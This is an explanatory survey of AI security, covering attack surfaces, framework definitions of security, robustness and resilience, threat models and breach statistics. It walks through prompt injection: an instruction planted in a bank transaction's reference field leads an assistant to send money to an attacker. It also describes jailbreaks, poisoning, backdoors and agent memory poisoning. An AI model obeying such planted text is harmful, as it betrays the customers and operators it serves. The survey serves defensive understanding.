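# Security of AI Systems Against Malicious Actors: Prevention, Mitigation and Recovery

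## What makes an AI system open to attacks that ordinary computer security does not cover?

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who deliberately try to make them fail, leak secrets or serve a harmful purpose. An AI system is a trained model together with its data, software, interfaces, tools and operators. The model is a mathematical function with numerical settings, called weights, that a computer has adjusted by working through examples. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, which is accurate for much of the work. An AI system runs on servers, is protected by passwords and depends on code that has bugs, so a thief with an administrator's password can steal from it without knowing any machine learning.

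Existing security frameworks cannot fully address several attacks on AI systems, according to the *AI Research* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These include evasion (altering an input so that the model gives a wrong answer), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and membership inference (working out whether the training data contained a particular person's record). In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of such attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace them to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. NIST (2026) released a draft successor focused on AI systems that act through tools on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

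AI systems are open to these attacks for three reasons. A model learns its behaviour from data, so a programmer cannot fix a flaw in it by correcting a line of code. Attackers can reach the model through the inputs it is designed to accept. And language models, the kind used in chatbots, receive instructions and data in a single stream of text.

### The parts of an AI system

A hypothetical online bank has two AI systems. A classifier scores each payment for signs of fraud, and the bank retrains it daily on new transactions. A language-model assistant reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and can issue refunds. Both are realistic, since a customer chatbot and a machine-learning fraud detector are two of the four scenarios in ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). An attacker can exploit each part of the bank's systems in a different way.

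| Part | At the bank | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past transactions, marked as fraudulent or genuine | Reading it exposes customers' payments; adding to it changes what the next classifier learns |
| Model weights | The learned numbers inside the classifier and the assistant | A copy of a costly asset, on which to rehearse attacks in private; changed weights can carry hidden behaviour |
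| Prompts | The bank's standing instructions to the assistant, such as its refund rules | Knowledge of the rules, or, with write access, control over how the assistant treats every customer |
| Retrieved documents | Messages, account records and help pages that the assistant looks up | A place to plant text that the model may obey |
| Tools | Account lookup and refunds | Customers' data and the bank's money |
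| Logs | Records of questions, answers and refunds | Private conversations; deleting entries hides the attack |
| Hosting | Servers, storage, cloud accounts and network | A route to everything above, and the means to shut it down |

Hosting is the part of an AI system that security engineers know best. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists weak authentication, poor backups and unpatched firmware among the weak points of hosting, and none of these is specific to AI. But such flaws matter more when the system runs a model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes how they can lead to AI-specific attacks, as when someone exploits a bug in the surrounding software and can then manipulate what goes into the model. Even read-only access helps an intruder, because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, knowledge of the training data, code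 or weights makes more powerful attacks possible.

Training data is harder to guard because much of it comes from outside the developer's organisation. ETSI warns that anyone using public data may discover poisoned material only after training, "if at all", and therefore requires developers to record where they got the data.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long classified harms by which of three goals they defeat: confidentiality, integrity or availability. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) finds that this scheme still applies to AI, although the assets at risk are different. Machine learning slightly broadens what each goal covers.

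Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. An attacker may get a medical model to reveal details of patients from its training data just by asking it questions. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent this, because the leak comes through the finished model's answers. Researchers tend to say "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", and they also use it for theft of the model's own details.

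Integrity means that nobody alters data, or how a system works, without authority. In the standard AI example, an attacker makes small changes to the surface of a stop sign so that a car's vision model classifies it as a speed limit sign. The attacker never touches the car's computer. The model file would still match its cryptographic hash, the digital fingerprint engineers use to check that a file is unchanged, so that check would not detect the attack.

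Availability means that the service works when people need it. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs chosen to make the model do as much computation as possible, so that other users have to wait. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text, cites fraud detection as a case where availability is especially important. If a bank's classifier stalls, the bank must either delay everyone's payments or let them through unchecked.

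### Why learned behaviour is hard to patch

Sinha and colleagues observe that small code changes fix many conventional vulnerabilities, which tend to come from isolated mistakes such as a badly set permission. A programmer can often repair an ordinary security bug by adding a missing check. By contrast, many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, for more than a decade but have made little progress in making classifiers resist them.

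AI models are open to these attacks because their behaviour comes out of training, for which developers choose the data and the method. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passed on the remark in 2023 that people "grew" large language models rather than created them. Suppose a bank finds that its classifier approves a certain pattern of fraudulent payments. No rule in the software permits that pattern. What the classifier treats as a normal payment is spread across its weights, and nobody can simply read it there. The bank can retrain the classifier on corrected examples, but this may also shift the scores of other payments, and some of those shifts may open new gaps.

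Under ETSI's requirements, developers must provide security patches "where possible" and have contingency plans for cases where no update is available. They should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. Updates are of limited use once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

Conventional computing also has flaws that no patch can remove. Sinha and colleagues give two good examples in response to researchers who regard AI and software as different in kind and want separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch. Neither does the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic across the internet and is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking known exploits, making new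 ones harder to develop and adding other layers of defence. Such flaws are notable exceptions in conventional computing, but they include many of the central problems with AI models. The shared tools for handling AI flaws are also less mature. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), AI has no widely accepted counterpart to the standard catalogues and severity scores for software flaws.

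Guardrails, the rules and filters that restrict what goes into or comes out of a model, also have a theoretical limit. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, proves that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a system built on a finite number of rules cannot prove every truth. Adding a rule to stop the latest successful prompt produces another finite set, so no patch can be final. The proof does not provide a way to find these prompts, and defences could still make the search very difficult.

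### Attacks through permitted inputs

Much of ordinary computer security consists of keeping people out or rejecting input that a program should not accept. Neither helps much against an attacker who uses a model in the normal way. Vassilev and colleagues describe "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and works through the same interface as every customer. They consider these the most practical attacks.

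At the bank, a fraudster with a valid account can make a payment, see whether it goes through, and try again with a different amount or at a different hour. Every one of these payments has the right format and comes from a customer who logged in correctly, so a firewall would not block them. ETSI's examples of suitable controls include limits on how often a person may query a model. Such limits slow the fraudster down, but the bank can hardly set them so low that real customers cannot pay their bills.

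Daily retraining increases the risk because the fraudster's payments become part of the next day's training data. An attacker can therefore use the same permitted channel to test the classifier and to influence what it learns.

Accepting ordinary language makes a system even more open to attack. A bank can at least set limits on each of the few fields in a payment, but a customer's message to the assistant can contain anything a person can write. The same request can also be phrased in endless ways, so a filter that blocks a known malicious sentence will miss a paraphrase of it.

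### Instructions and data in one stream

The third difference shows most clearly when an ordinary attack on the bank stands beside an AI-specific one.

The ordinary attack is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose the bank's website lets customers search their past payments, and its code pastes whatever they type directly into a database command. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a shop's name, and the database executes it and returns other customers' records. Programmers prevent this with a "parameterised query", in which they fix the command in advance and pass the customer's text separately as a value to look up, so the database cannot treat that text as a command. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that these attacks peaked around 2010 and that websites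 now rarely suffer from them.

The AI-specific attack is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text it should have treated as data. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (David C, 2023) outlines a version that closely fits the invented bank. An attacker sends a customer a transaction with an instruction to the assistant in its reference field. Days later, the customer asks the assistant whether they are spending more this month. The assistant fetches the recent transactions, including the attacker's. The model may then follow the planted instruction and send money to the attacker, who has not had to break into anything.

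The bank cannot use the fix for SQL injection here, because a language model has no separate slot for values. The assistant's software joins the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the list of transactions into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts what follows, one token at a time. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes the problem to the model's design. Every token, whether it came from the bank or from a thief, passes through the same attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the text affects the rest. Putting markers around the untrusted text or adding a warning helps, but such labels are not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

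Models may be able to tell instructions from data to some extent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured how far the internal representations of 300 instruction texts differed from those of 300 user texts at successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The distance was 0.61 at the first layer, rose to 0.91 at layer 8, and then fell steadily towards the layers that produce the output. The model therefore forms a partial distinction but loses some of it before it answers, which falls far short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. The test covered only one model, and part of the distance probably reflects the different wording of the two collections, since it was already large at the first layer.

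David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. On this view, the bank should assume that the assistant will sometimes obey the wrong person when deciding what to let it do. If the bank cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

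### Prevention, mitigation, recovery, and the question of abuse

Prevention keeps an attack from succeeding. For example, the bank can cut off the assistant's access to refunds while it reads text from strangers. Mitigation limits the harm of an attack that does succeed, for example by capping what the assistant can refund without a clerk's approval. Recovery returns the system to normal after an attack. The bank reverses the false refunds and goes back to a version of the classifier from before the fraudster's payments entered its training data. Vassilev's proof is a reason to invest in all three, because a bank that spends everything on prevention has no plan for a malicious prompt that succeeds.

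A fraudster might persuade the bank's assistant to write convincing scam messages to people who have never heard of the bank. This is abuse of a system rather than an attack on it, and institutions differ on whether AI security should cover it. ETSI's guide excludes misuse from its scope, but notes that controls such as access limits and logging also help against it. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws often make a similar distinction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, found that vendors were more likely to exclude a flaw when they defined it by a term such as "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to do what its provider has forbidden. Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, list misuse among the violations that attacks on generative AI can cause. Their boundary is more useful for a defender. Someone who talks the assistant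 into writing scam messages is defeating its safeguards with words, just like someone who talks it into an improper refund, so AI security has to deal with both.

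## What do the trustworthiness frameworks mean by security, resilience and robustness?

Governments and standards bodies describe a trustworthy AI system by listing the properties it should have. Nearly every list includes security, resilience and robustness, but the definitions differ. The differences matter because organisations use these terms to divide up work. When a fraudster adjusts a payment until a bank's classifier approves it, the incident is either a breach for the security team or an error for the people who trained the model, depending on the definition.

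### The main definitions

In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a guide that connects the group's work to data-protection law, lists the four parts of the robustness requirement: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. A fallback plan sets out what happens when something goes wrong, such as handing the decision to a person.

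The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a principle on robustness, security and safety in May 2019 and updated it in 2024. Under this principle, AI systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The principle sets a single goal for all three properties without defining them, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

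The joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) defined security in *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). It defined resilience and robustness in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which has headings for both but none for security. The subcommittee's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page on which members compare terms across its standards, gives the wording of these definitions.

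The US definitions are in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising.

Two research papers focus on the attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish security from safety by whether anyone intended harm. Vassilev (2025), in the paper that proves a limit on guardrails, asks whether an attack can make a system break its provider's policy.

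| Source | Security | Resilience | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019, as quoted by PANELFIT | Part of robustness, under "resilience to attack and security" | Under the same heading | Systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm" |
| ISO/IEC overview, 2020 | Protecting data so that each person or system can reach only what its "types and levels of authorization" allow | No definition | No definition |
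| ISO/IEC terminology standard, 2022, as quoted by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | No definition | "ability of a system to recover operational condition quickly following an incident" | "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" |
| NIST, 2023 | Maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that "prevent unauthorized access and use" | "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event" | Ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" |
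| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Being "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" | Keeping operations going during an attack, as part of security | Against natural change, part of safety; against attackers, part of security |
| Vassilev, 2025 | Withstanding attacks that aim to force a system "out of alignment" | No definition | Adversarial robustness, "defined similarly" to security |

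### Where the frameworks conflict

NIST treats resilience as part of security, which also covers avoiding attacks, protecting against them and responding to them. It groups robustness with accuracy, as part of being "valid and reliable". The EU expert group instead used robustness as the broad term and made security one of its parts. A company that calls its system robust in the EU group's sense is therefore making a claim about attacks, while in NIST's sense the claim is mainly about performance in unfamiliar conditions. The EU's AI Act has since listed robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties for high-risk systems, although *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds that the Act leaves robustness underspecified.

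Definitions of resilience differ on whether a system must withstand adverse events or only recover from them. NIST uses both meanings within a few lines. It first calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or if it can keep its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. It then describes resilience as a return to normal function. An older NIST definition, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Cyber Resilience*, requires both. The system must keep its essential functions running under stress, even in a weakened state, and then recover in the time its mission allows. This older definition is better for a contract because a supplier can't choose to meet only the easier requirement.

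ISO/IEC's 2022 terminology standard requires only quick recovery for resilience. A fraud classifier that fails under every attack but recovers within an hour would count as resilient. ISO/IEC (2026) is a later, separate standard on the resilience of systems in general. A draft of it, ISO/IEC (2024), defines resilience more broadly as the ability to provide a required capability in the face of adversity, whether by anticipating trouble, resisting it or recovering quickly. The draft also allows the required capability to differ from normal service, so a bank could decide that it only needs to keep processing small payments during an attack.

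In NIST's framework, security is wider than defence against malicious people. It includes resilience, which covers any unexpected adverse event, so recovering from a burst pipe in the server room is part of security. Many security engineers would accept this, since they have long planned for accidents as part of availability.

The definitions of robustness differ by a word or two. NIST took "a variety of circumstances" from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), while the terminology standard published in the same month has "any circumstances". No system can literally meet the stricter wording, since a classifier does not perform at all when its server has lost power. The wording is deliberately broad so that it does not exclude hardware failure, according to a note from a related ISO/IEC report that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces.

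An engineer cannot test a system's performance under every possible circumstance. In a draft standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC has proposed a narrower term, "stability", meaning the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A tester can check for stability once someone has listed the perturbations, but an attacker is not limited to those on the list.

Of the ISO/IEC definitions, the one for security is the oldest and fits AI least well. The subcommittee took it from a 2011 standard on software quality, and it covers only who may access which data. Yet the same ISO/IEC overview has a chapter on AI-specific security threats that includes data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model stealing. An adversarial attack such as putting stickers on a stop sign gives the attacker no access to data, so the overview treats it as a security threat even though it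 doesn't breach security as the overview defines it.

### Defining security by the attacker

According to Lin and colleagues, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. Safety, by contrast, means avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while one that writes malicious code after an attacker has used prompts to bypass its filters has a security problem.

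They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that noise has changed something. But an attacker on the line can change the text and attach a new checksum. To guard against this, Alice needs a message authentication code, a short number that nobody can feasibly compute without a secret key she shares with Bob. So a tool that works well against accidents may be worthless against an intelligent opponent, even when the damage to the message is the same.

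Vassilev defines his terms for a chatbot behind guardrails. He calls such a system aligned if it processes the prompts its provider's policy accepts and blocks the rest, and secure if it withstands attacks that aim to push it out of that state. His definition of adversarial robustness adds only that the attacks are deliberate and the adversaries capable. Treating security and robustness as nearly the same is reasonable in a study of attacks that arrive as prompts, where resisting manipulation is most of the task, but it leaves out a good deal when applied to a whole AI system.

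### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to particular incidents, as literally as possible, to show the gaps. It omits the OECD principle and ISO/IEC's terminology standard, which do not define security. In the last case, a subscriber to a writing assistant asks for scam messages and gets them without having to trick the assistant.

| Is it a security failure? | ISO/IEC overview | EU expert group | NIST | Lin and colleagues | Vassilev | Who can act |
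|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image fools a classifier | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a policy covers the outcome | Model developer; designer of the surrounding product |
| Poisoned training data | Only if the attacker lacked permission to change the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model then breaks policy | Whoever collects and checks the data |
| Jailbreak | Only if it exposes restricted data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model provider |
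| Stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Whoever stores the weights |
| Flooded service | Unclear: customers lose access they should have | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear: acceptable prompts go unanswered | Operator of the service |
| Harmful use by a paying customer | No | Unclear | Yes, as misuse | Yes by their examples, unclear by their definition | If policy forbids the request | Provider, by setting rules and closing accounts; police |

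The ISO/IEC overview and Vassilev's paper give almost opposite answers on theft and jailbreaks. A company that organised its work around data access would protect the weights but leave jailbreaks to the team responsible for the quality of the model's answers. A company that worked only from Vassilev's definition would test its prompts thoroughly but might assign nobody to protect the weights. Its tests would not reveal a theft, because stealing a copy of the weights doesn't change how the original model behaves.

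A definition based on permission covers only some poisoning attacks. An intruder who edits the bank's stored transactions has breached its access controls, but a fraudster who makes real payments, knowing that the classifier will learn from them, has used only the access that every customer has. A security team responsible only for access control would have no breach to investigate in the fraudster's case, even though it may be the only team trained to look for attackers.

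The sources disagree most about the paying customer, who has every right to use the service and does not attack it. NIST's definition of security can still cover this case because it includes resilience, which extends to "abuse or misuse" of a model. Lin and colleagues define security as resistance to attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The customer attacks none of these, yet Lin and colleagues also list preventing deliberate misuse among the tasks of security. They report that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* assigns the case to safety, which in that report includes keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", while security means resisting "technical interference" such as cyberattacks.

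A firewall will not stop the subscriber, so the provider has to decide which uses to forbid, look for people who break those rules and close their accounts. If it gives this job to its security team, the team needs a say in decisions about customers and policy as well as servers.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) avoid the argument over where to divide security from misuse by putting them in a single category, "Security and Misuse". Their paper, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, presents the scheme that their auditing firm uses. They count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk, so a common vocabulary is unlikely soon. Their own taxonomy separates leaks of personal data from security and puts them under "Privacy and Confidentiality", although confidentiality is one of the three classic goals of security.

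### Having one property without another

The rest of this comparison uses the narrower meanings. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when conditions change, and resilience is the ability to withstand disruption, degrade safely and return to normal.

A bank's fraud classifier could be robust but not resilient. It might score payments accurately during the holiday rush, in new currencies and when a field is missing. But if the bank had kept no earlier versions of the model and no record of which data it was trained on, a successful poisoning attack would force the bank to rebuild the classifier from scratch, with no fraud screening in the meantime.

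Another bank's classifier could be resilient but not robust. Its accuracy drops whenever customers change their habits. A monitor detects the drop within minutes, the bank switches to a few simple rules that hold back large payments, and engineers restore a working version by the afternoon. Customers put up with many small interruptions, but no failure lasts long. This might be acceptable for a fraud classifier, but a recovery that takes minutes is too slow for the vision system of a moving car.

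A system can also be adversarially robust but insecure. Even if no fraudster can alter a payment to fool the classifier, a thief could use an employee's weak password to copy the weights or the customers' records, or an attacker could shut the service down with a flood of queries. Adversarial robustness protects only against manipulated inputs or training data, while security also has to cover the hosting, the people and the tools.

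Ordinary robustness does not imply adversarial robustness, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a classifier wrongly approves one payment in a million. A bank that handles a million payments a day will let about one bad payment through each day by accident. A fraudster who discovers why that payment was approved can send it every hour. The bank can use average performance to estimate how often accidental errors will occur, but not how the classifier will perform against an attacker looking for the worst case.

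Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published test results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from March 2023, as an example. Testers placed email addresses in the text given to the model and counted how often it revealed them. When the prompt contained no examples of a model disclosing such an address, GPT-4-0314 revealed none. With one example, it revealed the address in 51% of trials, and with three, in 84%. The model is old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. But a tester who had used only the prompt without examples would have found no problem, and an average over the three conditions would have hidden how sharply the protection failed once examples were added.

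### Should safety and security stay apart?

The confusion is partly historical. According to Lin and colleagues, "AI safety" became prominent from the mid-2000s among people worried about hypothetical superintelligent systems. They mainly wanted to keep such systems beneficial and under control, and did not focus on human attackers. As AI came into wide use, some researchers broadened the term to cover nearly every harm, including crime. Computer security had meanwhile developed its own methods and community.

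Alice's checksum illustrates the best argument for keeping the fields apart. Testing a system against a large sample of realistic conditions is a good way to find accidents, but it gives little evidence of how the system would fare against an opponent who searches for the one condition the testers missed. An organisation that treats both accidents and attacks as "safety" may pass the sampling tests and believe that it has dealt with attackers. Lin and colleagues add that the two problems call for different experts, budgets and rules, with regulators demanding thorough testing before release for safety, and cybersecurity standards and incident-response plans for security. They also cite a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, which points to aviation and nuclear power as industries that often distinguish accidents from malicious acts.

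One argument for treating safety and security together is that many failures involve both. If someone takes over a self-driving car through its network connection, the takeover is a security breach and the crash that follows is a safety failure. An emergency shutdown switch is a safety device, but it protects nobody if an attacker can disable it. A design flaw can also create a security problem, as when a malicious person exploits an assistant that trusts whatever it reads. Lin and colleagues accept these points but still want to define safety and security separately within a single system of risk management.

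The remedies can conflict too. Publishing how a model works helps outsiders find its mistakes but may also help attackers find its weaknesses. Adversarial training, which uses manipulated inputs, can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. If separate departments are responsible for the two goals, each can improve its own results while worsening the other's, so somebody has to be responsible for choosing between the goals.

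Intent is also a poor basis for sorting incidents. An engineer who leaves the weights in a public folder by mistake exposes them as completely as a thief would. Under a definition based on confidentiality, this is a security failure from the start, but under one based on intent, it becomes a security failure only when an adversary is involved. Sometimes nobody can tell at first whether there is an adversary. When the bank's classifier begins to approve bad payments, customers may have changed their habits or someone may have poisoned the data, and the scores can look the same in both cases.

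Separate definitions are therefore most useful before an incident, when an organisation is choosing its tests and defences and has to decide which of them must work against an attacker. They are much less useful during an incident, because the bank needs to hold back the doubtful payments and preserve the evidence before it knows the cause. One team should have the authority to do both.

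## Who attacks AI systems, at what point and with what aim?

An organisation can choose sensible defences only after deciding which attackers it expects. Security engineers record that decision in a threat model, which states who the attackers are and what they want, know and can do. NIST's catalogue of attacks supplies much of the vocabulary for threat models of AI systems. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five axes: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

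### NIST's five axes

The catalogue first separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or scores, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The bank's fraud classifier is predictive and its assistant is generative. The catalogue then divides attacks by whether they take place during training or after deployment. An attacker who interferes with training data, labels, weights or code is poisoning the model. Once the model is in use, an attacker can try to fool it, slow it down or extract secrets from it.

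There are four possible goals, and misuse applies only to generative AI.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Fraud classifier | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | To deny other people timely, reliable use | Poisoned payments ruin its accuracy | Planted text stops it from answering |
| Integrity | To make the system serve the attacker's purpose | An altered payment passes as genuine | A planted instruction produces a false answer |
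| Privacy | To learn about the training data, the model or its users | Repeated queries yield a copy of the model | It reveals the bank's standing instructions |
| Misuse | To get around the limits on harmful use | Not in the catalogue | It writes scam messages |

The catalogue's index lists prompt injection under all four goals because it can cause any of these harms. The index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a component from an outside supplier, although this describes the attacker's route rather than a goal. The index is therefore better for finding harms a team has overlooked than for counting distinct attacks.

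For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, its labels, the model, the source code and the inputs the model receives in use, plus the ability to send queries. They call the one about labels "label limit" because the attacker's lack of control over them is often what matters. A fraudster can choose which payments to make, but the bank labels them as fraudulent or genuine before the next training run. He therefore needs a "clean-label" attack, which works without control of the labels. A backdoor usually takes two capabilities, since the attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later present it to the trained model.

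The last axis is the attacker's knowledge of the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it to see how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker can only query the system, and gray-box attacks lie between these extremes. Someone who downloads a model with published weights but has never seen its training data is a gray-box attacker in NIST's terms, and so is a fraudster who knows which details of a payment the classifier examines. An attacker's knowledge can also change during an attack, for example when someone with only query access steals a copy of the weights.

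### Attacks on agents

The 2025 edition devotes less than a page to the security of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It covers some relevant attacks elsewhere, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points to its treatment of poisoned document stores and malicious prompts that spread from agent to agent.

The November 2026 draft, Special Publication 2400-102, adds an index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one, according to NIST's announcement. The draft still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues now write "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions had "AI". NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI agent" as a system that can take in information and act on its own towards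 a specified goal, with no minimum level of intelligence. The term is therefore not limited to machines cleverer than people, and would cover the bank's assistant.

The older scheme fits agents less well because they make the distinction between training and deployment less clear. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes a malicious document that enters an agent's environment, corrupts its reasoning, stays in its memory and eventually triggers an unauthorised action. The agent misbehaves long after the attacker has gone, much as a poisoned model would, even though nobody has altered the training data. Attackers can also use an agent's privileges to do something they could not do directly, which is one of the goals listed in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents.

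*Agents of Chaos* (2026) instead sorts attacks by the mechanism that made them work. It has eight classes, including poisoned memory, attacks through tools and manipulation of an agent's plans, and puts each attack in exactly one. This suits an engineer deciding what to repair, while NIST's grouping by attacker goal is more useful to a manager deciding which harms matter.

MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, maintains a more practical catalogue called ATLAS. It records attackers' tactics (their aim at each step) and the techniques they use. ATLAS held 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and about 101 by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' training page *MITRE ATLAS*. Some of that growth reflects new attention to agents, so it does not mean that attacks rose by half. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which lets defenders tell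 laboratory results from better-attested attacks. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research setting. According to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and its contributors include several banks, such as JPMorganChase and Lloyds.

### The attackers and their means

Criminals mostly want money and take the easiest route to it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, reports that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on a model. The studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024, when few companies had given language models access to money or email, so the preference may be weaker now. Attackers also need less skill now that they can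 use AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords.

A competitor may want a copy of a model that was expensive to train. It can pay for a large number of queries and has staff who can train a new model on the answers. But a lawsuit could damage its reputation and cost it money, so using ordinary customer accounts is more attractive to it than breaking in.

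States have the most money and patience, so they can pay specialists for years, combine break-ins with recruiting employees, and pursue spying or disruption that brings in no revenue. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says that Russia, China and Iran have already used some of the main techniques, such as backdoors, prompt injection and data poisoning, in operations involving language models. This is an advocacy group's assessment, and it does not establish how often any of the three has attacked a company's AI system.

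Insiders need hardly any money because their jobs give them the access that outsiders have to steal. An engineer who prepares the bank's training data can change its labels, which a fraudster cannot do by making payments, and may know the classifier well enough for a white-box attack. The same applies to contractors and suppliers with access to code.

Ordinary users usually have only query access and a little spare time, but there are many of them. Some want an answer the provider has forbidden or a refund they are not owed, and others are just curious. People who never use the system can also attack it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an "external adversary" who can't talk to an agent but can plant text where the agent will read it. This requires only a web page or, at the bank, a small payment with a message attached.

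### How often attacks happen

The largest recent figures come from surveys of companies that had suffered a data breach. The Ponemon Institute studied 602 such organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 for IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The "one in four" in the title is a separate figure for malicious breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware.

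The corresponding figure in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) was lower, at 13%. The rise probably reflects a real increase, but companies also had more AI to attack, and IBM described the category slightly differently in the two years. Neither figure measures an average company's risk, because every organisation in the sample had already had a breach.

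The most common causes in IBM's data were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Attackers mainly came in through the software around the model, which supports Pustozerova and colleagues' view that attackers choose ordinary methods when those work.

For Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), researchers searched an archive of the public web for known patterns of planted instructions aimed at AI agents. Most of what they found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google acknowledges that the archive leaves out major social media sites. A search for known patterns will also miss new ones, and it cannot show whether any agent obeyed the instructions. The researchers saw few advanced attacks and concluded, according to SecurityWeek, that attackers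 had not yet used published research at scale.

Incident databases contain far fewer cases. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* notes that the database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Many of its entries are therefore not attacks. The analyst site AIMultiple keeps a smaller catalogue of incidents involving agents, which lists 47 security exploits in 2025 (roughly four a month) and 23 in the first five months of 2026 (between four and five a month). Counts this small depend heavily on which incidents the press notices.

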